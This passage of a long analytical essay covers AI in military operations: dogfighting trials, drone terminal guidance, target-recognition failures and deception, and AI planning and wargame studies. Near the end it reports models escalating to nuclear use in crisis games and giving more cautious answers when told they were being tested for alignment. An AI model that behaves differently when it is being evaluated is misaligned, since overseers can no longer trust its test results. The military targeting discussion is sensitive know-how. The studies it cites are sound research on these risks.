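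Petrov knew that the satellite system was new, and as an engineer who had worked on it, he didn't fully trust it. Operators checking the satellite images saw no missiles. Ground radar couldn't yet confirm or rule out an attack, because any missiles would still have been below the horizon. He also reasoned that the United States would start a nuclear war with hundreds of missiles, not five. He later said that he also had a gut feeling, and that he had put the chances that the alarm was real at about even.

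Only part of Petrov's judgement was intuition in Klein's sense. He had never seen a nuclear attack, so he couldn't tell from experience whether one was under way, but he did have experience of the warning system and its faults. The argument about five missiles was ordinary reasoning, which anyone can write down and a computer can carry out.

Suppose an officer starts with even odds. If there is a real attack, the officer thinks there is a 2% chance that the satellites will show as few as five missiles. If the alarm is false, the chance is 50%. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a real attack is then

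(0.5 × 0.02) / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.04, or about 4%.

The answer depends heavily on the 2%. Soviet leaders at the time feared a small surprise strike aimed at killing them before they could respond. An officer who put the probability of such a strike at 20% instead of 2% would get about 29%, which is not reassuring. No record of past nuclear attacks could have settled which figure was right, so a person would have had to give the computer that figure.

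Engineers in 1983 could have built a system that treated a warning of five missiles as doubtful and waited for a different sensor to confirm it. Soviet engineers later did something similar by checking the satellites' reports against those of a satellite in another orbit. The difficulty was thinking of such a safeguard beforehand. The false signal passed all the computer's checks because its designers hadn't foreseen that combination of sunlight and cloud. Petrov could doubt the whole system without knowing what had gone wrong with it. His judgement was also less vulnerable to exploitation than a fixed rule, which an enemy who discovered it could have exploited by attacking with five missiles.

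Machine learning alone wouldn't have solved the problem either. A neural network could have learned to recognise sunlight on clouds from enough examples, but nobody had examples of a real attack. Johnson argues that people, unlike machines, can infer the best explanation for something new. That was a fair description of most AI in 1983, but a modern language model can suggest that a sensor is wrong and explain why a real attack would be unlikely to start with five missiles. Its training data may also include accounts of Petrov's decision, so a convincing test of Johnson's claim would need a false alarm of a kind nobody has written about.

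Petrov's story is also a single case, and it is famous because he was right. An officer who trusted the same feeling during a real attack would have been disastrously wrong. Petrov needed resolve as well as insight, since he had to contradict the computer and answer for it. He later said that his colleagues were all professional soldiers, trained to give and obey orders, and that the world was lucky he was on duty that night. If so, the outcome depended on who was on duty, whereas a program would have given the same answer on every shift, right or wrong.

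## Where does AI fly and aim better than people, and where does it break down?

If a pilot's intuition is among the easiest kinds for a machine to match, AI should already fly and aim well. Since 2020 engineers have tested this by pitting AI against expert pilots, first in simulators and later in real aircraft, and AI has won some of the contests. It does worse in conditions that differ from its training, and an enemy has good reason to create such conditions.

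### Dogfights in a simulator

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials in 2019 and 2020. Eight teams trained programs to fly a simulated F-16 fighter in close-range air combat. The winner, Falco, from the small firm Heron Systems, then fought an F-16 instructor, call sign Banger, who had more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft. Falco won all five fights.

Aviation Week's *DARPA* describes how the rules of the final simplified combat. An aircraft did damage by keeping its opponent inside a narrow cone extending 3,000 feet ahead of its nose, so Falco never had to learn when to pull a trigger. The simulator also gave Falco the exact position and movement of both aircraft. Banger's virtual-reality headset showed information meant to match this (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022, *AlphaDogfight Trials*), but he had to read it from a display while flying.

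In real training flights, pilots must stay at least 500 feet apart and may not take nearly head-on shots. Neither limit applied in the simulator, and Falco relied on those shots. Banger said habits from training made him reluctant to fly that way. But he did not have to endure the g-forces of hard turns, which in a real aircraft would have affected him but not Falco.

In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), the programme's manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, praised the AI's skill "in this limited environment". He also suspected that the AI, Falco, might have been exploiting a quirk of the simulation, according to The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight*.

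Five fights are too few to show how large Falco's advantage was. A program that wins 55% of its fights would win five in a row about one time in 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Banger was also learning during the event, which Falco couldn't do. In the last fight he survived longer by changing tactics and leading Falco down towards the minimum altitude, a limit Heron's earlier programs had often broken when defending. Falco stayed above it and won, but nobody knows whether Banger would have found a way to win in another twenty fights.

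### Dogfights in real aircraft

DARPA and the US Air Force next put AI in control of the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. In September 2023 it flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of software over 21 test flights. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A but never had to take over during the dogfights.

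This time the AI had to obey the training rules. TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* describes automatic limits that keep the aircraft from colliding or flying outside its safe range, and quotes an official as saying that the AI never broke the rules. It also cites Colonel James Valpiani, the head of the test pilot school, as saying that in 2024 no civil or military process existed for certifying a machine-learning program to control a critical part of an aircraft, because engineers can't fully explain what such a program does.

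Officials didn't say at first who had won, The Washington Times (2024) noted. The best indication came from Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall, who rode in the X-62A in May 2024 while three versions of the AI fought a pilot with 2,000 to 3,000 hours of experience in about ten to twelve situations. Kendall called it "roughly an even fight" and thought the AI would have beaten a less experienced pilot, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In F-16 Dogfight, AI and Human Pilots Are ‘Roughly an Even Fight’*.

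We can't tell how much of the change from 5–0 to an even fight came from leaving the simulator, because the safety rules, weapons, pilot and software changed too. Kendall was also giving an impression rather than a score. Shield AI, which bought Heron, claims its AI pilot wins 99.9% of engagements, but Kendall's account is a more believable guide to real flying. The company's president gave TWZ the 99.9% figure without describing the opponents.

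### Fighting at long range

Modern fighters usually try to shoot before the pilots can see each other. Pilots then have to rely on radar and other sensors, whose readings may be late, wrong or jammed, so they cannot get the perfect information that Falco had.

Helsing's Centaur software has flown in this kind of combat. Saab (2025) announced that Centaur had taken control of a Gripen E fighter, carried out complex manoeuvres and signalled to the pilot when to fire. The weapons were simulated. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* explains that only the last of three tests between 28 May and 3 June 2025 was against a real aircraft, a Gripen D with a human pilot. Saab's announcement gave no score. According to GovConExec, Helsing says that Centaur trained for more than 500,000 simulated flight hours, about 250 times Banger's experience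 in the F-16. The flights are good evidence that software trained this way can work with a real fighter's sensors, but they don't show that it beats a good pilot.

In April 2026, the AI flying the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to make 27 intercepts in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). The target was a T-38 training jet (Ryan, 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*). The AI had to locate the other aircraft itself, which removed one of the most artificial features of the 2020 contest. But an intercept only puts an aircraft in position to attack, which is easier than defeating an opponent who fights back.

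The Air Force has also converted ordinary F-16s so that a pilot can flip a switch to hand control to AI. DARPA (2026) announced the jets' first AI-controlled flights in July and acknowledged that "many hard questions remain" about trusting AI in long-range combat. By September, AI was routinely flying mock dogfights within visual range, and long-range combat was the next step, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*.

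The US Air Force wants its new combat aircraft, which have no pilot on board to take over, to fly as wingmen for crewed fighters. One of them, the YFQ-44A, has flown alongside F-35s, but Newdick (2026), in *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*, reported in September that a true demonstration of teamwork was still to come. Four of the aircraft are now in their largest evaluations so far, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet*. The AI replaces the human wingman and complements the pilot of the crewed fighter, who gains extra sensors and weapons but also has another aircraft to direct.

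### Racing drones

Drone racing offers a cleaner comparison, because people and AI can fly identical machines around the same course. In 2023 researchers led by Davide Scaramuzza at the University of Zurich reported in Nature on Swift, a racing drone that used only its own camera, motion sensors and computer. It raced three human champions, who had a week to practise on the track, and it won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time. If Swift and the champions were evenly matched, Swift would still win at least 15 of 25 races about one time in five, so the win count alone is weak evidence that it was better.

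Swift lost four of the other ten races by hitting its opponent, four by hitting a gate and two because it was slower. The researchers noted that the human pilots could crash, recover and carry on if the drone still worked, which Swift had never learned to do. Its vision system depended on the track looking much as it had in training, so a change in lighting could have made it fail.

In April 2025 an autonomous drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi. It had a single forward-facing camera and reached almost 96 kilometres per hour. Autonomous drone racing had by then moved from a laboratory's own track to an outside competition, though the gates still stayed in fixed positions.

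### Why AI wins these contests

These contests suit reinforcement learning because a computer can score each flight by damage or lap time, and engineers understand the physics of flight well enough to simulate an enormous number of attempts.

DeMay and colleagues, who ran the AlphaDogfight Trials, trained their own practice opponents by having each new program fight stored copies of its predecessors, mostly those of similar or greater skill. Once the program won often enough, they stored a copy of it and started training the next version. Varied opponents keep the program from learning a trick that works against only one of them. Heron did something similar with a league of 102 programs, and Falco learned from at least four billion training examples in about five weeks.

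Reacting faster also helps. Swift took about 40 milliseconds to turn what it sensed into a command, whereas expert human pilots take about 220. A drone flying at 96 kilometres per hour covers nearly five metres in that 180-millisecond difference. But Falco succeeded while adjusting its controls only about ten times a second, whereas Heron thought many competitors did so about fifty times. Heron attributed its success to smooth flying, which kept Falco's aim steady and required it to anticipate its own path about three seconds ahead.

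Even in this favourable setting, developers left out the parts that were hard to learn. Heron's lead developer said data on when to fire a gun were "really sparse", because a pilot fires much less often than he moves the stick. Unlike much of ground combat, dogfighting is what DARPA's Tim Grayson called a "closed-world problem", meaning that the rules and possible moves are known in advance.

### The last few hundred metres in Ukraine

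AI has a narrower job in the small attack drones used in Ukraine. A pilot steers by watching video from the drone, but the picture often breaks up near the target because jammers drown out the radio signal or because hills and trees block it as the drone descends. Wood and colleagues discuss a remedy called "last mile targeting". The pilot chooses a target and marks it on the screen while the link still works. Software on the drone then takes over the steering for the last few seconds, finding the same object in each new video frame and keeping it in view until impact.

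Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated in March 2025 that such software raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. A crew would need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. She based the estimate on information from people who make and use the drones, not on a trial in which crews flew the same missions with and without the software. Makers of these systems have advertised similar gains, but they have an obvious interest in doing so.

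Other counts vary depending on which flights are included. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a London think tank, reported in February 2025 that 60–80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets. Jakub Jajcay, who served in a Ukrainian drone team, reported that 43% of its sorties hit. The rate fell to 20–30% when he included missions the team had to refuse for reasons such as bad weather or faulty equipment.

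Steering software helps only when a drone gets close enough for the pilot to mark a target. If half of all drones get that close and pilots hit with 40% of those, the overall hit rate is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. Software that raises the 40% to 90% would bring the overall rate to 45%, and even perfect software couldn't raise it above 50%. An overall rate of 80% requires at least 80% of drones to get close enough. Bondar's higher figures therefore probably describe good conditions or leave out drones lost on the way.

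The smaller gain would still be worth having. If a drone costs $500 and 20% of drones hit, each hit costs $2,500. If the software adds $100 to each drone and raises the hit rate to 45%, each hit costs about $1,330. The software also takes over the part of the flight that requires the most skill, so a new pilot's results should come closer to a veteran's. Finding targets worth attacking becomes more valuable, because each one is more likely to be hit.

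These figures are from early 2025, and both the software and the countermeasures have changed since. Tracking an object that a person has marked is easier than recognising one, because the software doesn't have to identify what the object is. It can still lose a target behind a tree, or start tracking a similar-looking patch of shadow instead.

### Conditions that training left out

AI's ability to recognise a target without help depends far more on its training images. In early 2024, Bloomberg reported that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, the Pentagon's main targeting system, which the corps was using. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%.

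Those numbers are nearly three years old and may not reflect how Maven performs today. But the underlying problem remains. In Anthropic's 2026 tests, AI-written drone software also did far worse against low-contrast vehicles than against clearly visible ones.

The cause is distribution shift. A network trained mostly on images without snow may recognise a tank by its dark outline against grass, which snow hides. A soldier who knows that a tank has a turret and a gun can look for those instead. Kallenborn's *Swords and Shields* says that fog, or a building that half hides a tank, could cause similar trouble, and that armed forces can't always foresee where they will fight.

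The software may also give no warning when it is wrong. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program that had learned to spot a missile in images taken at a slant. When testers showed it several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25% of the time but its confidence score remained around 90%, so an operator who trusted the score would have had no reason to check.

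Testing can miss such failures when the conditions that cause them are rare. If 2% of test images show snow, a program that gets every one of them wrong can still score 98%. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers may train a system on many climates but test it only in Europe, then keep adjusting it until it does well there. Those adjustments can make it worse in the tropics, even though its training included tropical images.

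Kallenborn cites Russia's Uran-9, an uncrewed combat vehicle, as an example of disappointing performance in the field. In Syria it struggled to spot enemies more than 1.25 miles away, and its sensors and weapons didn't work while it was moving. But its tracks and radio link were also unreliable, so the case is better evidence of the problems of fielding a machine too early than of the limits of AI.

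More data would solve some of these problems. An army can photograph its own tanks in snow every winter, and simulated images can fill some gaps. Data is harder to collect for rare or unrecorded events, such as the first use of a new enemy vehicle. A simulator helps with those only if its designers have thought of them.

### Enemies who hide, deceive and jam

An enemy, unlike bad weather, looks for whatever the software handles worst. Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a DARPA test in which engineers spent several days training a system to detect approaching US Marines. Eight Marines then tried to reach it unseen. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling, and one dressed as a fir tree. The system detected none of the eight. It had learned what walking people look like, whereas a human guard would probably have noticed the Marines giggling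 under the box.

That system was a prototype, and its engineers could have added somersaults and boxes to the training data the next day, but the Marines would then have tried something else. Some tricks work on machines without looking suspicious to people. Kallenborn mentions stickers on a stop sign that misled an autonomous car. He suggests combining several kinds of sensor, which makes such tricks harder. A painted sheet that looks like a tank to a camera won't give off a tank's heat.

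Onboard AI counters jamming of the radio link because the drone no longer needs that link. The defender then has to hide or disguise targets from the camera instead, with smoke, nets, camouflage or dummy vehicles. A dummy only has to fool the software if the software selects the target, without a person marking it first.

Engineers can adapt software quickly once they know what went wrong. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said that the X-62A team could update its AI from flight data and fly the new version within hours. An air force could then send the same improvement to every aircraft, whereas each human pilot has to learn it. But the X-62A returned with its recordings after every flight, and when an attack drone loses its video link and misses, its makers have little idea why.

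### Mistakes on easy questions

AI can misread images even when no enemy is trying to deceive it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 general-purpose models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four close variants. The top five models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single try, but they succeeded on an average of 86% of groups when they had to answer all four variants correctly four times each.

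The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its errors had been random, it would have got sixteen answers in a row right about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It actually did so 92% of the time, because its errors clustered on particular questions. It is therefore more dependable on most questions than the single-try score suggests, and less dependable on a few.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The models most often misjudged positions or directions in an image or miscounted objects, and they repeatedly had trouble with partly hidden objects. Giving one Google model more time to reason raised its consistency on visual questions only from 67% to 70%, compared with a rise from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also revealed consistent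 weaknesses in current models.

Neither test involved military images, and a specialised target recogniser may do better at its one job than a general model. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so their error rates don't apply to ordinary pictures. The results are still a reason not to judge a weapon by its best performance, because a crew needs to know how often it will work on a slightly different street, with a lorry parked partly behind a wall.

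### People fail too

A defender of military AI can fairly reply that people also make mistakes when surprised or deceived. In April 1994 two US fighter pilots with good eyesight and long training flew past two helicopters over northern Iraq to identify them. No enemy was trying to confuse the pilots, but they mistook the American Black Hawks for Iraqi Hinds and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard.

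AI should therefore be judged by whether it makes fewer mistakes than people under the same conditions, but few of these tests measure that. The Maven figures compare soldiers with software but don't show soldiers' accuracy in snow separately. People are presumably less accurate in snow too, so the gap there could be smaller than the software's drop from 60% to below 30% suggests. The test with the eight Marines also didn't check whether a human guard would have spotted them.

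Kelly and colleagues also tested people, who did less well than the benchmark's name implies. Four people each answered one question from each group once, without tools, and were right 91% of the time. All four were right on 86 of the 136 questions, or 63%. The top five models gave four correct answers in a row on 94–98% of individual questions. The comparison is inexact because four people answering once differs from one person trying four times. It is also selective, because the researchers kept only questions that at least three of the four people had solved.

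People and the models differed most in the kind of mistakes they made. In the larger set of questions the researchers chose from, people did best on visual questions, at 84%, and worst on mathematics and reasoning. The 18 models did best on mathematics, at 98%, and worst on vision, at 83%. A person watching the same screen could therefore catch some of a model's visual errors, but only with enough time to look.

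Models also tended to make the same mistakes. On one spatial question, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, although most did well on the other three. Human pilots differ in training and temperament, so a decoy that fools one may not fool another. But drones running the same software are likely to fall for the same decoy, so an enemy who finds one that works can use it against all of them until someone changes the software.

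## Can AI plan and command a military operation?

A military operation may need thousands of people to do different jobs at different times for the same purpose. A staff plans how they will do this, and a commander decides whether to accept the plan. AI can now draft parts of these plans much faster than people can, and sometimes better. There is much less evidence that AI can do the rest of a staff's work, or a commander's.

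Suppose a division tells a brigade, a force of several thousand soldiers, to cross a river and seize a town by Friday. In the process the US Army teaches, the brigade's staff first works out why the division wants the town, what the enemy has there and how much time is left. The commander gives guidance, such as how much risk to accept. The staff then drafts several courses of action, such as attacking over the nearest bridge, or pretending to attack there and crossing upstream. It plays each out against an imagined enemy, compares the results and recommends one. The commander accepts, changes or rejects it, and the staff turns the decision into orders for each unit.

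US Army doctrine distinguishes the "science of control", which covers the staff's systems and procedures, from the "art of command", which includes timely decisions and leadership. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) argue in *AI Command and Staff* that AI may assist with control but can't take over command.

### Planning a river crossing

An early test used a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) gave the language model GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from military doctrine and asked it to plan an attack across a river with four bridges. The attacker had 16 units and the defender 17. The plan gave each unit one order to follow for the whole battle. The game added ten points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and subtracted ten for each retreat over a bridge and each friendly unit lost.

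For comparison, one human expert played the same battle 15 times. On average, the best version of COA-GPT scored 3.4% less than the expert, lost more units and destroyed fewer of the enemy's. COA-GPT did best after people had advised it, and their advice included much of the tactics, such as splitting the main force to attack both enemy artillery units.

The expert had an advantage over the model because he or she could change orders throughout the battle. But the enemy mostly waited in fixed positions, so neither planner had to anticipate a clever response. The scoring also gave equal weight to losing a unit and destroying an enemy one, while a commander with few reserves might give more weight to losses.

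COA-GPT's clearest advantage was speed. It produced a plan within seconds, and a person could revise it in a few minutes. An earlier program needed 112,000 simulated battles to learn this one scenario, whereas COA-GPT could plan for a new map without further training.

### The US Air Force's exercises

Since 2025 the US Air Force has compared AI tools with its own personnel in a series of two-week exercises called DASH. In the second, in the summer of 2025, both had to choose a weapon for each target. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the tools answered in less than ten seconds and were about as accurate as people. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, a Space Force general said that the software generated ten options in roughly eight seconds, while people produced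 three in 16 minutes, but that some of the software's options weren't viable. For example, it might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud.

More options aren't always better. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems, or around 300 per problem. Before a simple correction, 70% of one tool's solutions were valid. At that rate, 90 of the 300 would be invalid, and an officer would need five hours to check all 300 at a minute each.

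The third exercise, in September 2025, was closer to the work of a military staff. American, British and Canadian personnel and the AI tools each drafted courses of action for problems such as moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the tools took less than a minute, while people took about 19 minutes, and that 97% of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid, compared with only 48% of the people's options.

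Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project, described several caveats to this result in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People also had to work with unfamiliar, unclassified data instead of their usual networks. The company behind the best tool had adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written briefings into a form its software could use. In a war, someone would have to keep doing that as new reports arrived.

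Some of these conditions are realistic, however, because staffs in a real war also face unfamiliar problems under pressure. Everyone in the exercise received about 20 pages of documents beforehand. People often forgot or misremembered them, while the best tools retained everything, which is a real advantage for a planner.

Both accounts compare the best tool with people in general, and the best human team may have done much better than 48%. Neither explains who scored the plans or whether the judges knew which came from machines. Drafting courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing a plan that units can carry out. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

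In May 2026 the Air Force linked three of the steps together. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley (2026) quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and completed five or six in that time with the new tool. Whether the force then needs fewer officers depends on how much work its commanders want done, as with software that searches drone footage. Officers at the exercise judged the tools with the developers sitting behind them, and Henley doesn't report what share of the plans was sound.

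*DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley) describes a further exercise in July 2026. It doesn't give scores comparing people with AI either, but it quotes Ohlund as wanting to pose ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems would test command better, but they would be much harder to score.

### Plans that look right

An AI's plan can convince experts and still fail. In July 2025 Wilcox and Metcalf's colleagues watched officers on a US Army War College course play a wargame set in the Pacific. One team could use GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked valid, but it didn't account for limits on resources. The team took thirty minutes to notice, and even then one member said, "The machine said it was okay." They nearly lost the game because of the delay. A newer model might well have accounted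 for the limits, but a staff would still need to check.

Newer models are good at convincing experts. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College* describes how faculty panels gave ChatGPT and Google's Gemini the college's oral examination. The questions covered allied strategy, military culture and how to keep hostile powers from establishing a presence in the Western Hemisphere. Both models earned an A-minus. The college's students are senior officers, most with about twenty years' service. The examiners can therefore assume that students have many abilities the exam doesn't test, such as running a headquarters, but they can't assume that a model has them.

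### How language models behave in a crisis

In a crisis, leaders have to decide how far to escalate as well as how to do it. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso et al., 2024) compared 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with three OpenAI models. In a fictional confrontation between Chinese militia boats and a US aircraft carrier group near Taiwan, the players recommended responses to the president from a list of 21 actions. GPT-3.5 and the experts chose 16 of the actions about equally often. The number fell to 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. Their choices weren't necessarily worse, because the game had no correct answers.

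All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also made more use of a new AI weapon to select targets. Each model simulated a whole team's discussion, and Lamparth and colleagues found a "farcical harmony" in the results. Even telling the model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. A staff is useful partly because its members disagree, so one model playing every member would be a poor replacement.

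In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both players secretly chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and announced an intention that didn't have to match it. The table's win counts exclude games between copies of the same model.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use |
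|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats and attacks led the other side to de-escalate only 25% of the time. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, in one game. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulation sometimes replaced a player's move with a more extreme one to represent accidents.

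GPT-5.2 changed the most when it faced a deadline. It rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game against the other models when there was no deadline, but it used them in every game and usually won when there was one. An army that had tested it only without deadlines would have badly misjudged how it would behave under one. Payne concedes that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, which may explain part of the change.

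Payne's games had no human players, so they don't show that people would have been more restrained. The instructions described one side's leader as tolerant of risk, and in some scenarios the players were warned that a country would lose its allies if it backed down. Both people and models may also take more risks in a game, where nobody will die.

Larger studies suggest that models' advice in a crisis is inconsistent. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) posed 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8% and 23% of the time. Seven of the eight did so most often when advising North Korea. When given the same prompt five times, a model gave the same answer every time on only 43% of these prompts.

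That figure sounds worse than it is. A model that gave its usual answer 85% of the time would give it five times in a row on only 44% of prompts (0.85⁵). But the inconsistency was uneven, and on a third of the prompts fewer than four of the five answers agreed. A commander who asks a question only once wouldn't know whether it was one of those. Human advisers may be inconsistent too, but Jensen and colleagues didn't test any.

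Small changes in wording also affect models' answers. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 recent models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average answer was 20.7. It fell to 7.3 when Chupilkin added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", and all 20 models gave lower scores. The chance of success had the most effect on the answers of 17 models before the sentence was added, while civilian casualties had the most effect on 12 afterwards.

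Chupilkin doesn't conclude that the models were deceiving anyone. The sentence may only have changed which considerations they emphasised, as a superior's remark might influence a staff officer. Either way, a model that looks cautious in a safety test may give more warlike advice in a headquarters.

Officers may also refuse to use advice from AI. Lushenko, of the US Army War College, surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about AI in strategic-level deliberations. Their trust depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations. The study, published in 2026, measured officers' trust in AI and did not test how well AI performs.

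### Does command need a kind of reasoning that AI lacks?

Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen, who study international relations, argue that AI would be unfit to command however much these results improved, because it reasons in the wrong way. They say command needs abduction, which means inferring an explanation for something surprising. For example, the brigade's scouts might find that the enemy has left one bridge standing. The enemy may have run out of explosives, may want the bridge for a counter-attack, or may hope the brigade will crowd onto it under artillery fire. Hunter and Bowen argue that AI can't make such inferences because it only learns patterns from past cases, which is induction.

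Wilcox and Metcalf agree, and cite another exercise, from July 2025. Army strategists in training used GPT-4o while drafting a US response to a Chinese cyber-attack. The students failed to consider Taiwan, and the model didn't mention it. Neither the scenario nor the students' papers had mentioned Taiwan, so Wilcox and Metcalf blame the model's lack of abduction. But its training data must have included a great deal about Taiwan and conflict with China, so a program that only repeated past patterns should have raised it. Nor does missing Taiwan show a lack of abduction, since the students missed it too and people are capable of abduction. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal.

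A 2026 language model can suggest explanations for the intact bridge and what the scouts should look for next, as it can with Petrov's false alarm. Diagnosing an illness is a standard example of abduction. Microsoft's system did this better than physicians in simulated cases, although it could choose among diseases doctors already knew.

Payne's games suggest that AI can be weak at the next step, deciding how seriously to take an explanation. In one game, Claude noted that GPT-5.2 had so far held back from using nuclear weapons, but that "desperation may override those constraints". Claude still predicted only a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 threatened an all-out nuclear strike and won. Human commanders have made similar mistakes, so Claude's error is a reason to measure this ability rather than assume only people have it.

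A good test would use an exercise in which the opposing commander tries something new. Researchers would give officers and a model the same reports and collect from each an explanation of what the enemy was doing, with a confidence rating. They would then compare the explanations with the opposing commander's written orders. The exercise would have to be new to both the officers and the model.

### Knowing what will happen if

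In a related argument on the website War on the Rocks, Denzel holds that operational art, the skill of arranging battles and movements to achieve a strategic aim, needs causal reasoning under uncertainty. A planner has to know what will happen if the brigade destroys a bridge, which is different from knowing what usually happens near destroyed bridges.

Past records can mislead about causes. Suppose heavy artillery fire raises an attack's chance of success from 80% to 90% against weak positions, and from 20% to 40% against strong ones. Commanders sensibly use it mostly against strong positions, which are the target of 80% of attacks with heavy fire but only 10% of attacks with light fire. In the records, attacks will then have succeeded 74% of the time with light fire and 50% with heavy fire. Software that learned only this pattern would wrongly recommend less artillery.

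A current language model can explain this mistake, which many statistics textbooks describe. The mistake is harder to notice in thousands of reports that don't record how strong each position was, and people have trouble noticing it there too. Reinforcement learning avoids the problem by trying actions out, but usually in a simulator whose designers decided how the enemy reacts.

In Payne's games without deadlines, Claude's forecasts of its opponent's next move were off by an average of 85 points on a scale where all-out nuclear war was 1,000. That is fairly accurate, but a planner also needs to forecast how the enemy would respond to each of several options. An exercise with a live opponent could test this. Officers and models would predict the response to every course of action, and the organisers would then pick one at random and carry it out. Without the random choice, planners would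 learn only about the options that already looked best.

### Friction, morale and purpose

Clausewitz used "friction" to mean the accidents, delays and misunderstandings that make simple things difficult in war. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) draws on Clausewitz to argue that calculations can't capture courage, the will to fight or the enemy's reactions. In Vietnam, the United States measured its progress by counting enemy dead. Units exaggerated the counts to please their superiors, and a later study found that only 2% of American commanders thought the measure effective.

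An AI that learned from those counts would have reached false conclusions, but people reached the same conclusions without AI. The example is a reason not to trust a bad measure, whoever uses it. It also suggests that a faster planner could make things worse by acting on the false numbers sooner.

Morale is harder for machines to deal with. Gallitelli describes a database of 752 battles fought between 1904 and 1991, which is tiny by the standards of machine learning, and attempts to turn morale into a formula have had little success. A language model can read that a battalion hasn't slept for three days and allow for that in a plan without needing a formula. But it relies on someone reporting this, and a commander who visits the battalion may see exhaustion that its officers haven't admitted. Researchers could measure how much such visits help by asking officers and a model to predict from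 reports which units will struggle in an exercise, then letting the officers visit the units and revise their predictions.

Wilcox and Metcalf add that good commanders have an emotional bond with their troops, which software can't replicate. The bond may matter more for getting soldiers to carry out a plan than for making one. A commander with that bond could still use a machine's plan, so the bond is a better argument for keeping human commanders than for keeping large staffs.

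An operation's original aim can also stop fitting the situation. If the brigade takes the town two days early and finds the road to the enemy's capital open, someone has to decide whether to go on, perhaps with reserves that another brigade was expecting. A model could identify the opportunity and estimate the losses and resources involved, and an exercise could test whether it points out that its orders no longer fit. But whether to adopt the new aim depends on what the government wants from the war, and neither the model nor a brilliant staff planner would have the authority to decide that.

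### Could AI commanders outdo human ones?

In a 2025 War on the Rocks article, as Wilcox and Metcalf summarise it, Andrew Hill and Dustin Blair suggest that commanders may come to carry out strategies devised by advanced AI that work even though people can't understand them. Results in games give this some support. AI has beaten the best players of Go and poker, and by 2022 it had reached human level at Diplomacy, a board game that requires negotiation and deceit as well as planning.

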